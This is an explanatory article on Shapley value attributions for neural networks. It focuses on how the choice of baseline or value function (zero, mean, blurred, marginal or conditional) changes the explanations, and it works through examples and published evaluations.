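# Shapley value attribution for neural networks and the choice of baseline value

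## What the Shapley value computes for a neural network

Shapley value attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a rule for splitting the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. Applying it to a neural network (a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with internal numbers learned from examples) requires finding out what the network would output if some of its inputs were missing. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so researchers replace each one, often with a fixed number called a baseline value. The explanation changes with the number they choose.

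An attribution is a number that measures one input variable's share of the output. An input variable can be any unit that receives credit, such as a column of a table, a patch of an image or a word of a sentence. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the attributions measure how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. Attributions are positive for variables that pushed the output up and negative for those that pushed it down. They describe the model rather than the world. When Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, let a neural network overfit purely random data, the attributions described what the network had learned, even though what it had learned was worthless.

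A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the products, so a natural attribution for variable $i$ is its product, $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this attribution implicitly compares $x_i$ with zero. A neural network has no such product for each input, because its layers mix the inputs before they reach the output.

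Hiding one variable at a time and measuring how far the output moves can miss the influence of redundant inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its values is 1. The result is still certain when either value is hidden, so both seem irrelevant, although together they are the whole reason for the result. Detecting the influence of redundant inputs requires hiding several at once.

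### The network as a game

Game theorists already had a formula for that situation. Chen and colleagues introduce it with the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. $N$ is the full set of $n$ employees, and $S$ is the set of those who come. The function $v(S)$ gives the profit for every possible $S$, including the empty set $\emptyset$, when nobody comes. The marginal contribution of employee $i$ is the change in profit when $i$ joins a group $S$ already at work, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This contribution depends on who is in the group, because a second electrician, for example, usually adds less than the first.

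For a neural network, the players are the input variables, and the value function $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the variables in $S$ are present. So $v(N)$ is the ordinary output on the full input, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output when every variable is absent. The Shapley value of variable $i$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the sets it could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

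Here $|S|$ is the number of variables in $S$. The weights look arbitrary until one writes the same quantity another way. Let the variables arrive one by one, in some order $\pi$, and let $\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}$ be the set of those that arrive before $i$. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

a plain average over all $n!$ orders. The two formulas agree by a counting argument, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A given set $S$ makes up exactly the predecessors of $i$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, because its members can arrive in $|S|!$ ways and the variables after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. With three variables, joining nobody has weight 1/3, joining either one of the others has weight 1/6, and joining both has weight 1/3. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as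 a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

The Shapley values for the two-word review "not bad" can be worked out by hand, because the words can be added in only two orders. Suppose a network scores sentiment, with positive numbers for praise, and its scores (invented here) are 0 when both words are absent, −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and 2 for both together.

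| Order of arrival | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 − 0 = −1 | 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| "bad", then "not" | 2 − (−3) = 5 | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

All the credit goes to "not", and the Shapley value of "bad" is zero. Yet "bad" does affect the network's score. It lowers the score by three points if it is added first and raises it by three points if it is added second, and these changes cancel. A Shapley value of zero therefore does not prove that a variable has no effect.

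The same averaging solves the problem in the "1 OR 1" example. If every combination of 0s and 1s is equally likely, the expression has a 3/4 probability of being true when neither value is known. Learning that either value is 1 raises this probability to 1. The value revealed first therefore contributes 1/4 and the second contributes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each value 1/8.

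### What the axioms guarantee

There are many other ways to average marginal contributions. The case for this one rests on four conditions, or axioms, which it alone satisfies.

Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the output with everything present and the output with everything absent. In the example, the attributions 2 and 0 add up to 2 − 0. Symmetry requires equal credit for two interchangeable variables, meaning that $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither. Two pixels get the same attribution if adding one gives the same output as adding the other, whichever other pixels are visible.

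Linearity requires that if a score is the sum of two networks' scores, each variable's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two networks. The same holds for any weighted sum. Sundararajan and Najmi justify this by calling attribution "a kind of forced linearization of the function". A method that reduces a complicated function to one number per variable should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has. The last axiom, dummy, gives zero to any variable that never changes $v$, whichever set it joins. A variable with a value of zero is not necessarily a dummy, as the word "bad" shows.

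Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions for every possible $v$. The proof starts with simple games in which a group $T$ earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency fixes each amount at $1/|T|$. Every game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these simple games, where the weights measure interactions, the effects of players acting jointly. Linearity therefore determines what each player gets in every such game. A nonzero $v(\emptyset)$ doesn't affect the result, because adding a constant to $v$ leaves all marginal contributions unchanged.

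This is a strong result, but it applies only after someone has chosen $v$. In the company example, the profit figures supply $v$, whereas a neural network is a function that accepts complete inputs, and the analyst has to construct $v$ from it. Two analysts who construct it differently can disagree about every variable, even though both satisfy every axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of constructions in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is too harsh if it means that the theorem is useless, because it rules out every other way of dividing up a given $v$. But it is a much weaker reason to trust one particular set of attributions than it sounds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also says that the choice of value function substantially affects the attributions.

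The axioms, including the dummy axiom, hold for $v$, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as statements about the model itself. Suppose a network ignores an applicant's age completely. If $v$ fills in the missing variables with guesses based on the known ones, learning the age changes those guesses, which changes the output, so age still receives credit.

### Counting the cost

The subset formula requires $v(S)$ for every subset of the variables, and $n$ variables have $2^n$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 variables, which require about a million evaluations. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 variables. The problem is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Faster methods exist for special kinds of model,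 such as decision trees, and Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms for computing or approximating Shapley values of models.

The simplest way to approximate the ordering formula is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. To estimate the Shapley value of variable $i$, Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw a random order and a random input $y$, then build two versions of the input being explained. In both, the variables before $i$ in the order keep their real values, and those after $i$ take their values from $y$. Variable $i$ keeps its real value in one version and takes its value from $y$ in the other. The difference between the model's two outputs is one sample, and the average over many samples approaches the Shapley value.

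The number of samples needed depends on how much the marginal contributions vary. In the "not bad" example, each draw gives "not" either −1 or 5, both 3 away from the true value of 2. The standard error is 0.3 after 100 draws and 0.03 after 10,000. For models that output probabilities, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that about 65,000 samples per variable suffice in the worst case to keep 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the truth, however many variables there are. Variances were much lower in practice, and on small data sets where they could check against exact values, about a thousand samples per variable gave a reasonably low error. The total number of samples still grows with the number of variables. On a medical data set with 279 variables, explaining a single prediction of one slow model took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

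With images and long texts, researchers therefore usually group inputs into larger players. They combine adjacent pixels into patches, sometimes called superpixels, and tokens (the fragments of text that language models read) into words or whole sentences. The results are also easier to interpret than fifty thousand separate numbers. But grouping changes the game, and a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' original values. Suppose that a three-word phrase scores 1 when complete and 0 if any word is absent. Each word gets 1/3. If we merge the first two words into one player, that player and the third word each get 1/2, whereas the first two words previously had a total of 2/3.

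### Which output to explain

A classification network computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities, so $v$ could measure either a logit or a probability. In the two-class case with a single logit, the logit equals the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive class. The analyst also has to choose which class to measure. This is usually the class the network predicted, but it can be any class.

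Converting a model's output from log odds to probability can change the Shapley values in ways that a change of units cannot. If the "not bad" scores are treated as log odds and converted, the probabilities of a positive review are 0.50 with no words, 0.27 for "not", 0.05 for "bad" and 0.88 for both. The Shapley values are then about 0.30 for "not" and 0.08 for "bad". The value for "bad" was zero on the log-odds scale, and a change of units would have left it at zero. It changes because the probability curve flattens towards its ends. Adding "bad" lowers the log odds by 3 when it comes first and raises them by 3 when it comes after "not", so the two effects cancel. In probability, the same two steps are a fall of 0.45 and a rise of 0.61, which do not cancel.

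Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, showed how Shapley attributions depend on the choice of output for two standard statistical models, logit and probit, with two independent, normally distributed variables. In log odds, each attribution depends only on the variable's own coefficient and its distance from its average. In probabilities, it also depends on the other variable and on how widely both vary. For an input that is exactly average in both variables, in a model that leans towards the positive class, the log-odds attributions are both zero and the probability attributions are both positive. If the output is the final yes-or-no decision, the attributions jump at the threshold, so two almost identical loan applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. Kumar and Chandran found that the choice of output can change an attribution's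 sign and which variable matters most for the same model.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found that the ranking of variables changed with the scale. It regards log odds as the natural output of the model and probabilities as often the better way to communicate a finding. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, prefers log odds because explaining probabilities can compress the attributions of the input cues. Switching scales requires no additional model calls, because the same outputs can be used for both. If $v$ averages the output over several possible values of the absent variables, the order of averaging and converting matters, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. For example, log odds of 0 and 4, equally likely, average 2, but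 averaging the corresponding probabilities and then converting to log odds gives about 1.05.

Which of these outputs to explain depends on the purpose. A bank forecasting its default rate has reason to explain probabilities, while a rejected applicant has reason to ask about the decision. In either case, an attribution is incomplete unless its output is specified.

### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley's 1953 paper, "A Value for n-Person Games", stated three axioms, which are listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry. One of them combined efficiency and the dummy condition, which later authors split into two axioms. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied the formula to individual predictions of classifiers. An early version of their method, from 2009, computed $v(S)$ by retraining the classifier on each subset of the variables. The 2010 version kept the original classifier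 and averaged its output over all values the absent variables could take, weighted equally. This made the method usable on any model, and its explanations described the original classifier rather than retrained versions of it.

The name under which most people now meet the method is SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing explanation methods all approximate a model near one input by the same kind of formula,

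$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if variable $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They then asked for three properties. The formula must match the model's output when everything is present. A missing variable must get no credit. And if the model changes so that a variable's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, its attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three, so any of the six methods that computed something else had to be breaking at least one of them.

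Lundberg and Lee also showed how to compute the Shapley values by regression. Their method, Kernel SHAP, evaluates the model on a selection of subsets and fits $g$ to the results by weighted least squares, with weight $(n-1)/\bigl[\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)\bigr]$ on subset $S$. If $g$ is fitted to all subsets, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Even then, $g$ may fit poorly, because attributions can add up to the full output and still be a bad guide to the model's output when a few particular variables are absent. On one set of language questions in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the median share of variation that the additive formula captured was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log odds (the two figures are not directly comparable, since the targets differ).

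The uniqueness theorem in the SHAP paper has the same limit as Shapley's own, since it holds only for a given mapping from sets of present variables to inputs that the model can process. Lundberg and Lee had to supply this mapping because, as they put it, "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values". They averaged the model's output over the values the missing variables might have had.

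Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that a player in a game is unambiguously present or absent, as when an employee stays at home and is not at work. An ordinary image network, however, needs a number for every pixel, and a zero typically means black, which is still a colour. In the "not bad" example, somebody had to choose what the network would read in place of "not" before it could return −3 for "bad" alone. If another, seemingly equally reasonable filler had produced −1 and left the other three scores unchanged, the Shapley values would have been 1 for "not" and 1 for "bad".

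## Replacing an absent input with a fixed value

The simplest filler for an absent input is a number chosen in advance. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ the input to explain, and $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$ a list with one baseline value for each variable. The value function is then

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, b_{N \setminus S}),$$

where the variables in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all the others take theirs from $b$. Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley values of this game baseline Shapley. It is cheap by the standards of the field, since each $v(S)$ takes one run of the network. With every variable absent the network receives $b$ itself, so $v(\emptyset) = f(b)$ and the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. They divide the gap between two outputs, and changing $b$ can change both the size of the gap and the way it is divided.

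### How the answer depends on the baseline

In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$, replacing the baseline $b_i$ with the actual value $x_i$ changes the output by $\beta_i(x_i - b_i)$, whichever other variables are present, so this is the Shapley value of variable $i$. The attribution $\beta_i x_i$ from the previous section is the case where $b_i = 0$. Suppose a credit model adds 0.1 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 40 thousand. Income receives +4 with a baseline of zero, and −2 with a baseline of 60 thousand, the average in some population. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the applicant's income with different baselines.

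Linear models are the easy case, because the baseline of one variable has no effect on the attribution of another. A product is enough to break this. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - b_1)(3 + b_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - b_2)(2 + b_1).$$

| Baseline $(b_1, b_2)$ | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(N)$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
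|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | −2 | 5 |

The two variables have equal attributions under the first baseline, and $x_1$ has a negative attribution under the last. The attribution of $x_1$ depends on the baseline value for $x_2$ through the factor $(3 + b_2)$, so a badly chosen baseline for one pixel can distort the attributions of other pixels. Baselines at which the output is zero might seem to represent an absence of input, but they can give different attributions. The output is zero at both (0, 0) and (2, 0), yet the first splits the credit evenly and the second gives all of it to $x_2$.

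### Zero credit for a variable at its baseline

Variable $i$ receives zero attribution whenever $x_i = b_i$, as in the third row. The network then receives the same number for variable $i$ whether the variable is present or absent, so the masked inputs for $S$ and $S \cup \{i\}$ are identical. Every marginal contribution of $i$ is therefore zero, and so is their average. This holds for any network $f$, including one whose output depends heavily on variable $i$.

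If the baseline image is entirely black, every pure black pixel on the back of a photographed killer whale receives an attribution of exactly zero, even if the network recognises the animal by its black back. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates this with integrated gradients, a related method that adds up the network's slopes along the path from $b$ to $x$ and also gives these pixels zero. A baseline of any other single colour, such as white, has the same problem with pixels of that colour. In the paper's medical example, zero stands for a missing blood sugar reading, so a patient whose blood sugar really is zero gets no attribution for it, although such a level would be fatal.

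Sundararajan and Najmi use the same property deliberately. To explain why an applicant was refused a loan, they suggest a baseline that copies the applicant's own values for everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Age then receives zero, and all the credit goes to variables the applicant can change, such as education. That may be the more useful explanation for the applicant, but it could mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the bank discriminates by age, because age would receive zero however strongly the model relied on it.

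### Why the axioms leave the baseline free

The axioms of the previous section are conditions on $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi restate them for the network itself, so that the dummy axiom gives zero attribution to any variable that $f$ never uses. They show that conditional expectations can break this guarantee. For inputs that vary continuously, infinitely many rules satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry in this form, so they add two more axioms. Affine scale invariance requires that a change of units must not change the attributions, so a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a variable never lowers the output, then increasing its value in $x$, with all else fixed, must not reduce its attribution.

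Baseline Shapley is the only rule that satisfies all six, given some minor technical conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi leave efficiency out of their final list, but the proof relies on it. Without it, a rule that doubled every attribution would satisfy the rest. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) had left open whether economists' uniqueness theorem for cost sharing also holds for functions that can fall as well as rise, and this result settled the question. In cost sharing, several users divide the cost of a service, the baseline is always zero demand, and the cost never falls when somebody demands more.

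The 2020 proof turns any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. Affine scale invariance lets us shift each variable so that its baseline is zero, and flip its sign if the input lies below the baseline. The function may still decrease in places, so the proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the sum increase everywhere. By linearity, the attributions for $f$ are those for the sum minus those for the added function. The sum and the added function each define a cost-sharing problem, so the older theorem determines their attributions.

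The first step of this proof shifts any baseline $b$ to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. It determines one set of attributions for each combination of network, input and baseline, and all four rows of the table are equally consistent with it. Affine scale invariance doesn't favour the number zero either. It requires the analyst to convert the baseline along with the data, so a baseline of 0 °C becomes 32 °F. An analyst who uses 0 in both the Celsius and Fahrenheit versions of the model has chosen two different temperatures and should expect two different explanations.

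Sundararajan and Najmi call the free choice of baseline "useful flexibility", because the baseline can express what the user wants to compare the input with. They also concede that sometimes there is "no compelling choice". *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) has a compelling choice when it divides a portfolio's risk among its assets. It replaces an absent asset with one whose return is always zero. An investor could hold such an asset, whereas an absent pixel has no comparable real counterpart.

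### Zero, mean and blurred baselines

No theorem guides the choice of value, so researchers have mostly relied on a few conventions. One is the zero baseline, which sets every absent variable to 0. In an image with raw brightness values, 0 is black. But software commonly subtracts the average colour from each image before the network receives it, and 0 then represents that average colour. Two analysts who both report a "zero baseline" may therefore have used different baseline images.

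Whether zero removes information depends on what zero means in the data. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains networks that predict physical processes, and it includes both cases. In a model of heat, zero is the absence of heat. In a model of fluid seeping through porous rock, the input is the rock's permeability at each place, and zero permeability makes the rock watertight, so masking a cell with zero adds a barrier that the fluid has to flow around.

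A mean baseline sets each absent variable to its average over the data. The average is meant to be uninformative because it is typical, and in tables it often works tolerably well for quantities such as income. For a yes-or-no column coded as 0 or 1, the mean might be 0.3, a value no individual has. In images the mean is usually grey, and Ren and colleagues object that grey dots scattered over a picture may form new edges, as may black dots. By their own measure of what masking leaves behind and adds, the mean does better than zero on handwritten digits but worse on small colour photographs, so neither is reliably better. Stiller and colleagues also use a mean computed within each sample. This avoids treating absent cells as watertight rock, but those cells then carry the sample's own average.

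Blurring replaces each absent pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, where the weights shrink with distance, so the baseline differs from image to image. It is meant to remove content without introducing a foreign colour. It removes fine detail, such as texture and sharp outlines, but keeps low-frequency content, the broad areas of light and colour. A pixel in the middle of a clear blue sky is almost the same after blurring, so it gets almost no credit, even if the network uses the blue to recognise an aeroplane. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the method favours pixels that differ from their surroundings.

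They also tried to remove the blind spot with a baseline that moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so that no pixel can equal its baseline. But this turns dark areas white and light areas black, and the result resembles a photographic negative in which the whale is still clearly visible.

The value used to mask part of an input can affect a network's prediction as much as the part left visible. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which hiding a small part of a photograph made convolutional networks (image networks built from detectors of local patterns) predict the wrong class, wherever the hidden part was. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask and not to the rest of the picture. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a network images that contained only the baseline. The network confidently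 predicted a class for most of the baselines they tried. In those cases, the output $f(b)$ is far from neutral, and the attributions measure differences from the network's prediction for the baseline.

Picard and colleagues measured how much information a baseline removed by how far the network's logits fell, and how strange the masked images were by their distance from ordinary images in the network's internal features. Baselines that removed more information also produced images that were further out of distribution, meaning less like the training data. None of the usual baselines did well on both measures. Baseline Shapley is particularly exposed to this trade-off because nearly all the inputs it evaluates mix real and filler values.

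### What measurements of sensitivity show

Sturmfels and colleagues compared image baselines to find the best one, but did not declare a winner. They applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, an image classifier, on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. For each baseline, they removed the pixels with the most credit and recorded how fast the logit for the correct class fell, since a good attribution should find the pixels that matter. Averaging over baselines drawn from the training images or from random noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of the credited area, there was little difference between the methods, or between them and random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

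The success of blurring in the blurring test suggests a circularity, because removing pixels in a test requires a filler, just as computing the attributions does. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on one network, ResNet50, with over 2,000 images, and found that changing only the test's filler changed the ranking of the methods. They proved that this happens even for a linear model. If the test sets a pixel to zero, the output changes by $w_i x_i$, so methods that rank pixels by this product do best. If the test adds random noise to the pixel, the change depends only on $w_i$ and the noise, so methods that rank by the weight alone do best. Pixel-removal tests therefore can't compare baselines neutrally.

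Evidence from tabular financial and medical data has the same weakness. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value on logistic regression and tree-based models. In a test that removes the most credited variables first, where lower is better, the zero baseline scored 0.11 and the mean baseline 0.19. The reported uncertainties, 0.08 and 0.13, are about as large as the difference between the scores. Despite its better score, the zero baseline also produced attributions that did not agree with those from methods that draw replacement values from the data.

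*OperatorSHAP* has the most instructive comparison because it reports both a score and the attributions behind it. Stiller and colleagues divided the rock in the seepage model into cells and attributed the network's prediction at a single point to the permeability of each cell, first with a zero baseline and then with the mean of the sample. For each baseline they trained a separate explainer, a second network that outputs attributions directly. Their faithfulness score, explained below, has a maximum of 1. With 64 cells, the score was 0.904 for the zero baseline and 0.963 for the mean. With 1,024 cells, it was 0.950 for zero and 0.985 for the mean. They concluded that the choice of baseline did not meaningfully affect faithfulness.

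The attributions, however, differed greatly between the two baselines. Stiller and colleagues also computed reference attributions for each baseline, using 300,000 runs of the network per explanation. With 1,024 cells, the median correlation between the zero-baseline and mean-baseline references was −0.24. For a second process, a chemical spreading through a material that absorbs some of it, the correlation was −0.02. In the example they plot for the rock, the zero baseline concentrates the credit in the cells around the chosen point, since watertight cells there would cut that point off, while the mean baseline spreads the credit over the whole field. Noise in the references is unlikely to explain the difference, because integrated gradients, computed separately under each baseline, correlated at 0.95 or more with the corresponding reference in all four cases.

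The faithfulness score hardly registers this disagreement because of the way it is built. It tests whether the attributions of the variables in a set $S$ add up to the change in output when those variables are present:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\bigr]^2}{\sum_S \bigl[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - m\bigr]^2}.$$

The sums run over 10,000 randomly drawn sets, and $m$ is the average of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over them. Because $v$ depends on the baseline, the zero-baseline attributions are tested on how well they predict the effect of making cells watertight, and the mean-baseline attributions on the effect of making cells average. Both sets of attributions can pass, since the tests are different.

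Even for a linear model, two baselines can give very different attributions that both have an $R^2$ of 1. Let $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and let the input be (1, 2, 3). The baseline (0, 0, 0) gives attributions of 1, 2 and 3, and the baseline (−2, 0, 2) gives 3, 2 and 1. Each set reproduces its own $v(S)$ exactly for every $S$, so both have an $R^2$ of 1, and $f(b)$ is 0 in both cases, yet the correlation between the two sets is −1. $R^2$ measures how close the variables' effects are to additive under a given baseline, and how accurately those effects have been estimated. It does not measure whether the baseline was sensible, and the only way to learn whether two baselines agree is to compare their attributions directly. Stiller and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the baseline with every attribution.

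The same caution applies to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which describes Shapley values as "robust to the choice of baseline". The claim rests on a test of a fast approximation method with three baselines, in which absent nodes took the mean value, all zeros or all ones. On 30 small graphs per baseline, the approximate values closely matched the exact values computed with the same baseline, with a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) of at least 0.976. The test shows that the approximation is accurate for all three baselines, even though they define very different games, with outputs $v(S)$ that varied about 30 times as widely for all ones as for the mean. It does not show whether a given node would receive similar credit under each baseline.

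## Averaging over the values an absent input could take

If no single baseline value is an obvious choice, an analyst can average the network's output over many values of the absent variables. The average weights each value by its probability, and researchers disagree about whether those probabilities should depend on the values of the variables that are present.

Let $X$ be an input drawn at random from the data, and let $\bar{S}$ be the variables outside $S$. The marginal expectation takes the absent values from the whole data set, whatever the present variables are:

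$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr].$$

The conditional expectation takes them only from cases that match the present variables:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and weight is absent for someone two metres tall. The marginal expectation averages the model's output over everyone's weight, while the conditional expectation averages it over the weights of people who are two metres tall.

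The marginal version averages the network's output over many randomly chosen rows of the data. For each row, the input keeps the variables in $S$ from $x$ and copies all the others from that row. Each row acts as a fixed baseline, so the resulting Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over those rows. Copying the absent values from a single row preserves their correlations with one another. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product $x_1 x_2$ whose factors are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Its average is 0.5, but drawing the two factors from separate rows would give 0.25.

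The simplest way to compute the conditional version is to average the network's output over only the rows that agree with $x$ on every variable in $S$. Adding another variable to $S$ removes the rows that disagree with $x$ on that variable. The resulting change in the average is the variable's marginal contribution.

Both value functions equal the average output when no inputs are present and $f(x)$ when all are present, so their attributions have the same sum. If the inputs are independent, the two functions are identical.

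### How correlated variables share the credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example with two variables that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. For the input (1, 1):

| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(N)$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
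|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The two rows differ only in $v(\{2\})$, because learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$.

Weaker correlations move less of the credit. Take $f = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, where both variables are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The marginal attributions are $\beta_1 x_1$ and $\beta_2 x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives the conditional ones:

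$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent variables, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.99, the formula gives them 2.495 and 2.505, which barely reflects the difference between their coefficients.

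### The case for marginal averaging

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal expectation as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with the marginal expectation instead. They treat the network as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output. An experimenter finds the effect of one cause by setting it to a chosen value and leaving the others alone. Changing the height entered into a program does not change the weight entered, however closely the two are related in people. The absent variables should therefore keep their usual distribution, which the marginal expectation gives them.

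Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, defining the correct attribution as the coefficient times the variable's distance from its mean. The marginal attributions came closer, but for a linear model that product is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Their causal argument therefore supports their position much better than this test does.

Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample shows how much credit the conditional version can give to a variable the model does not use. The model is $f = y^2$, the input is (5, 5), and $\epsilon$ is a very small probability.

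| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | $f = y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is close to 2.5. Only the first row has $x = 5$, so learning $x$ reveals $y$ and raises the conditional expectation to 25. Adding $y$ first also raises it to 25. Whichever variable is added first therefore contributes 22.5 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each variable 11.25. Marginal averaging gives the whole 22.5 to $y$. If $x$ were an applicant's ethnicity, an auditor who relied on the conditional attributions could conclude that the model used it.

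Sundararajan and Najmi also say that conditional attributions break linearity, but their example changes the set of players between games. When $y$ is the only variable, it gets 22.5 for the function $y^2$. It gets nothing for the function $x$, in which it does not appear, and 13.25 for the sum $x + y^2$, where both variables are players. If both variables take part in all three games, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25, so linearity holds.

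The example does show that conditional attributions depend on which variables the analyst lists, including ones the model never receives. Chen and colleagues found this in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of variables to explain, the conditional version gave it credit and the other variables became relatively less important, while the marginal version gave it zero.

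### The case for conditional averaging

Marginal averaging can create impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where it can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". The network's training data include no such person, so they don't constrain its output for that input, but the explanation still uses that output.

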